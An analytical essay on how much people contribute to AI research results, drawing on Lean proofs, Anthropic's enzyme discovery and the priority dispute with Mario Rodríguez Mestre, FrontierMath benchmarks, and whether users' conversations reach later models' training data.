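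OpenAI's figure shows that the agents often still depended on people, but not what people gave them. An intervention could be an original idea, a missing password or permission to continue. The figure counts only successes, so it can't show how often the task failed even though people intervened. Most of the agents' work was implementation, such as coding, running evaluations and fixing research infrastructure, and very little was high-level planning. People therefore contributed mostly before the task began, which a count of interventions leaves out.

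### Checking the result

In mathematics, a program can do much of the checking. The proof assistant Lean, for example, verifies every step of an argument written in its formal language. The proof and the rules of logic determine the result, so a pass adds nothing new to the corpus, though it can be very informative to a model that was unsure of its argument.

After a model proves a result, a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains in its report on Astra's ten results. This can take much less reading than the proof itself. Alpöge's first Lean proof had about 17 million lines, and thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic later used Claude to shorten it to 76,000.

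People can contribute very little to a solution. In August 2026, a team at Anthropic had Claude agents translate a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The agents worked largely on their own for eleven days. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Mathematicians had proved the theorem decades earlier, so the agents were mostly using information already in their training data.

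In biology, often no text contains the answer and no program can calculate it. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most of the recent discoveries made with AI have come in fields where verification is relatively fast, and that checking results in the life sciences is more complex and expensive. Someone has to make the molecule and measure what it does. The measurement is information the training data lacks, but it comes from the experiment. The scientist contributes by choosing the experiment, carrying it out properly and noticing when something has gone wrong.

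### The enzyme discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The gene for that enzyme sits beside a gene for an unknown protein and a row of short repeated DNA sequences. The repeats resemble CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

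Anthropic's scientists chose the type of enzyme and gave AI agents five examples. About 950 agents then searched DNA databases for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes of that type, and picked 20 for closer study, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. The agents wrote their own search software and decided which leads to follow, and people carried out the laboratory experiments. On this account, most of the outside information came from the databases, which hold DNA that many other scientists collected from the ocean, soil and elsewhere.

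Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to his account in the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a republished New York Times article, he came across the enzymes in 2022 and nicknamed them "jumbotrons" after the jumbo phages that carry them, which are large viruses that infect bacteria. He said he shared a draft of his dissertation and an unpublished manuscript about the enzymes with Claude while using it for coding, writing and administration. The New York Times reviewed messages and other materials from Mestre that seem to show Claude was extensively involved in his research.

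Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, but credited Claude with recognising the repeats and the additional protein, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Mestre says his Copenhagen group found those parts more than a year earlier, so the disagreement about priority is limited to them. Both statements can be true if Claude independently recognised what the group had found but hadn't published.

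It is harder to tell whether Mestre's conversations influenced the search. He points out that jumbotrons are rare, that their RNA genes are hard to distinguish from random sequences, and that Anthropic's agents turned to the same 2022 experiment his group had analysed. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre also says that "coincidences happen" and that everyone in the field does more or less the same things.

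The similarities are weak evidence against the denial. The agents had access to the data from the 2022 experiment, and anyone looking for RNA from jumbo phages would have had good reason to use them. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, says many in the field also know about these enzyme systems. A company Mestre had advised filed a patent application in 2023 covering the enzymes he found. Such applications normally become public after 18 months, so part of his work may have entered the training data that way.

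Anthropic's denial is also broader than its published policy suggests. In August 2025 it began asking consumers for permission to train on their chats, though having permission doesn't mean it used them. Anthropic could make its claim easier to check by publishing the exact instructions it gave the agents, which it hasn't done, and by repeating the search with a model whose training data ended before Mestre shared his manuscript. If the older model also found the repeats, his chats would have been unnecessary. A failure would be less informative, because an older model might just be worse at biology.

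If the agents did find the system independently, Mestre's unpublished findings could probably have been derived from public data. The findings would then not have been strictly new to the corpus, if the corpus includes the DNA databases. Knowing them would still have saved up to about 20,000 agent-hours of searching.

### What models do without help

Mathematicians use Google's AI co-mathematician to direct a group of AI agents that search the literature, explore examples and try to prove theorems. In *AI co-mathematician*, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) from the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is built on, scored 19%.

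The system was designed for collaboration, but nobody worked with it on this test. Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and the developers couldn't see either. The improvement from 19% to 48% therefore came from the software around the model, which pursues several approaches in parallel, makes the agents review one another's work and gives them tools. The score doesn't measure what mathematicians add when they use the system, which would require giving it the same problems with and without a mathematician in charge. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) notes that a later review of the whole FrontierMath collection found errors in 42% of the problems.

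Epoch AI's newer benchmark, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), tests models working alone on problems nobody had solved. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose 68 conjectures from the open Erdős problems for their difficulty and interest. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. It succeeds only if the proof checker Lean accepts a complete proof or disproof.

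Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems under these rules, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The success rate is low, but the result is strong evidence that human help isn't always necessary, because no proof of any of the 68 was known when the benchmark was created in August 2026, and the checker would have rejected a lucky guess. People had still chosen the problems, approved their formal statements and written the papers in the library.

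By October 29, 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, but that total includes solutions from outside Epoch AI and from attempts with larger budgets, so one can't attribute all of them to models working alone. Because some attempts with larger budgets succeeded, a failure on a $300 budget may reflect the budget more than any missing human insight. Epoch AI also keeps a separate collection of open problems, and in September 2026 it changed its policy for recording solutions there that people and AI reach together.

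The amount of human help can fall between these extremes. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes an AI that wrote proofs in Banach space theory, a branch of analysis, without a mathematician supplying the next lemma or deciding how to use each intermediate finding. In some cases, then, people can get research-level mathematics from an AI without guiding each step.

In AI research, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its automated researchers' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 people. The comparison was not direct, so it doesn't show how those people would have done with equal time and computation, or whether they could have improved the automated researchers' methods.

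### Comparing people, models and teams

To show that a person adds something, an experiment has to measure the person alone, the model alone and both together on the same problems. Suppose a person solves 30% of a set of problems and a model solves 60%. If their successes are independent, their separate attempts will together solve 72% of the problems. A team that scored 55% would have done much better than the person alone, who might well feel that the collaboration had worked, but worse than the model alone. A team that scored 70% would have solved nearly as many problems as the separate attempts combined. To exceed 72%, the two would have to solve problems together that neither could solve separately.

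*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding AI tended to help when people were the better of the two. When the AI was better, adding people tended to make the results worse, presumably because they sometimes overruled correct answers.

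These experiments ended before today's models existed, and many of them asked people to make a single decision, such as classifying an image. A person who picks a research question or supplies unpublished data can contribute more than someone who accepts or rejects an answer. The average therefore probably doesn't apply to projects like the Riemann proof, but it is a good reason not to assume that the person contributed whenever a collaboration succeeds. The pattern also fits the earlier results on users' corrections, which helped most when they contained something the model couldn't work out.

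### Whether joint work reaches later models

Some joint work certainly enters training. Cursor, for example, updates its coding model every few hours using interactions with programmers. The evidence is much less clear for joint work on research, where the best-documented dispute concerns the fluid equations.

The programmer Simon Willison says that Alpöge and Buckmaster had worked on their problem for almost a year and made extensive use of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI says it accessed no specific user data to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. But Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes the company as saying it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine reports that OpenAI gave the New York Times a more strongly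 worded statement the following day. Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether the company used their data and isn't accusing anyone.

Removing names from a conversation doesn't remove the ideas in it. The Indian Express' *Navier-Stokes problem* describes a similar concern from the mathematician Andreas Thom, who asked whether his private ChatGPT conversations had informed an earlier result by OpenAI. A researcher there told him "that did not happen", but Thom said this didn't make clear whether the company had trained on the conversations. Denying that anyone looked up a user's chat during a project doesn't rule out that the company trained on it months earlier.

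The pair's breakthrough came on August 15, and OpenAI began its own attempt on September 1, so OpenAI would have had only about three weeks to collect the finished argument and train on it. Earlier drafts are a more likely route into the weights because there was much more time to collect and train on them. Models usually need many varied restatements to learn a fact, so a single mention of an idea would probably leave little trace. But researchers who discuss the same problem for a year restate their ideas many times without meaning to.

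People's contributions reach later models more surely through publication. Epoch AI warns that once anyone solves one of its Erdős problems, the solution may enter the training data of later models, and it plans to compare those models only on problems that were still open when their training data ended. As of October 29, 2026, every model it had tested had a published training cutoff of June 2026 or earlier, before the first solution. A later model may be able to reproduce those proofs, including any ideas people contributed, because they were in its pretraining data.
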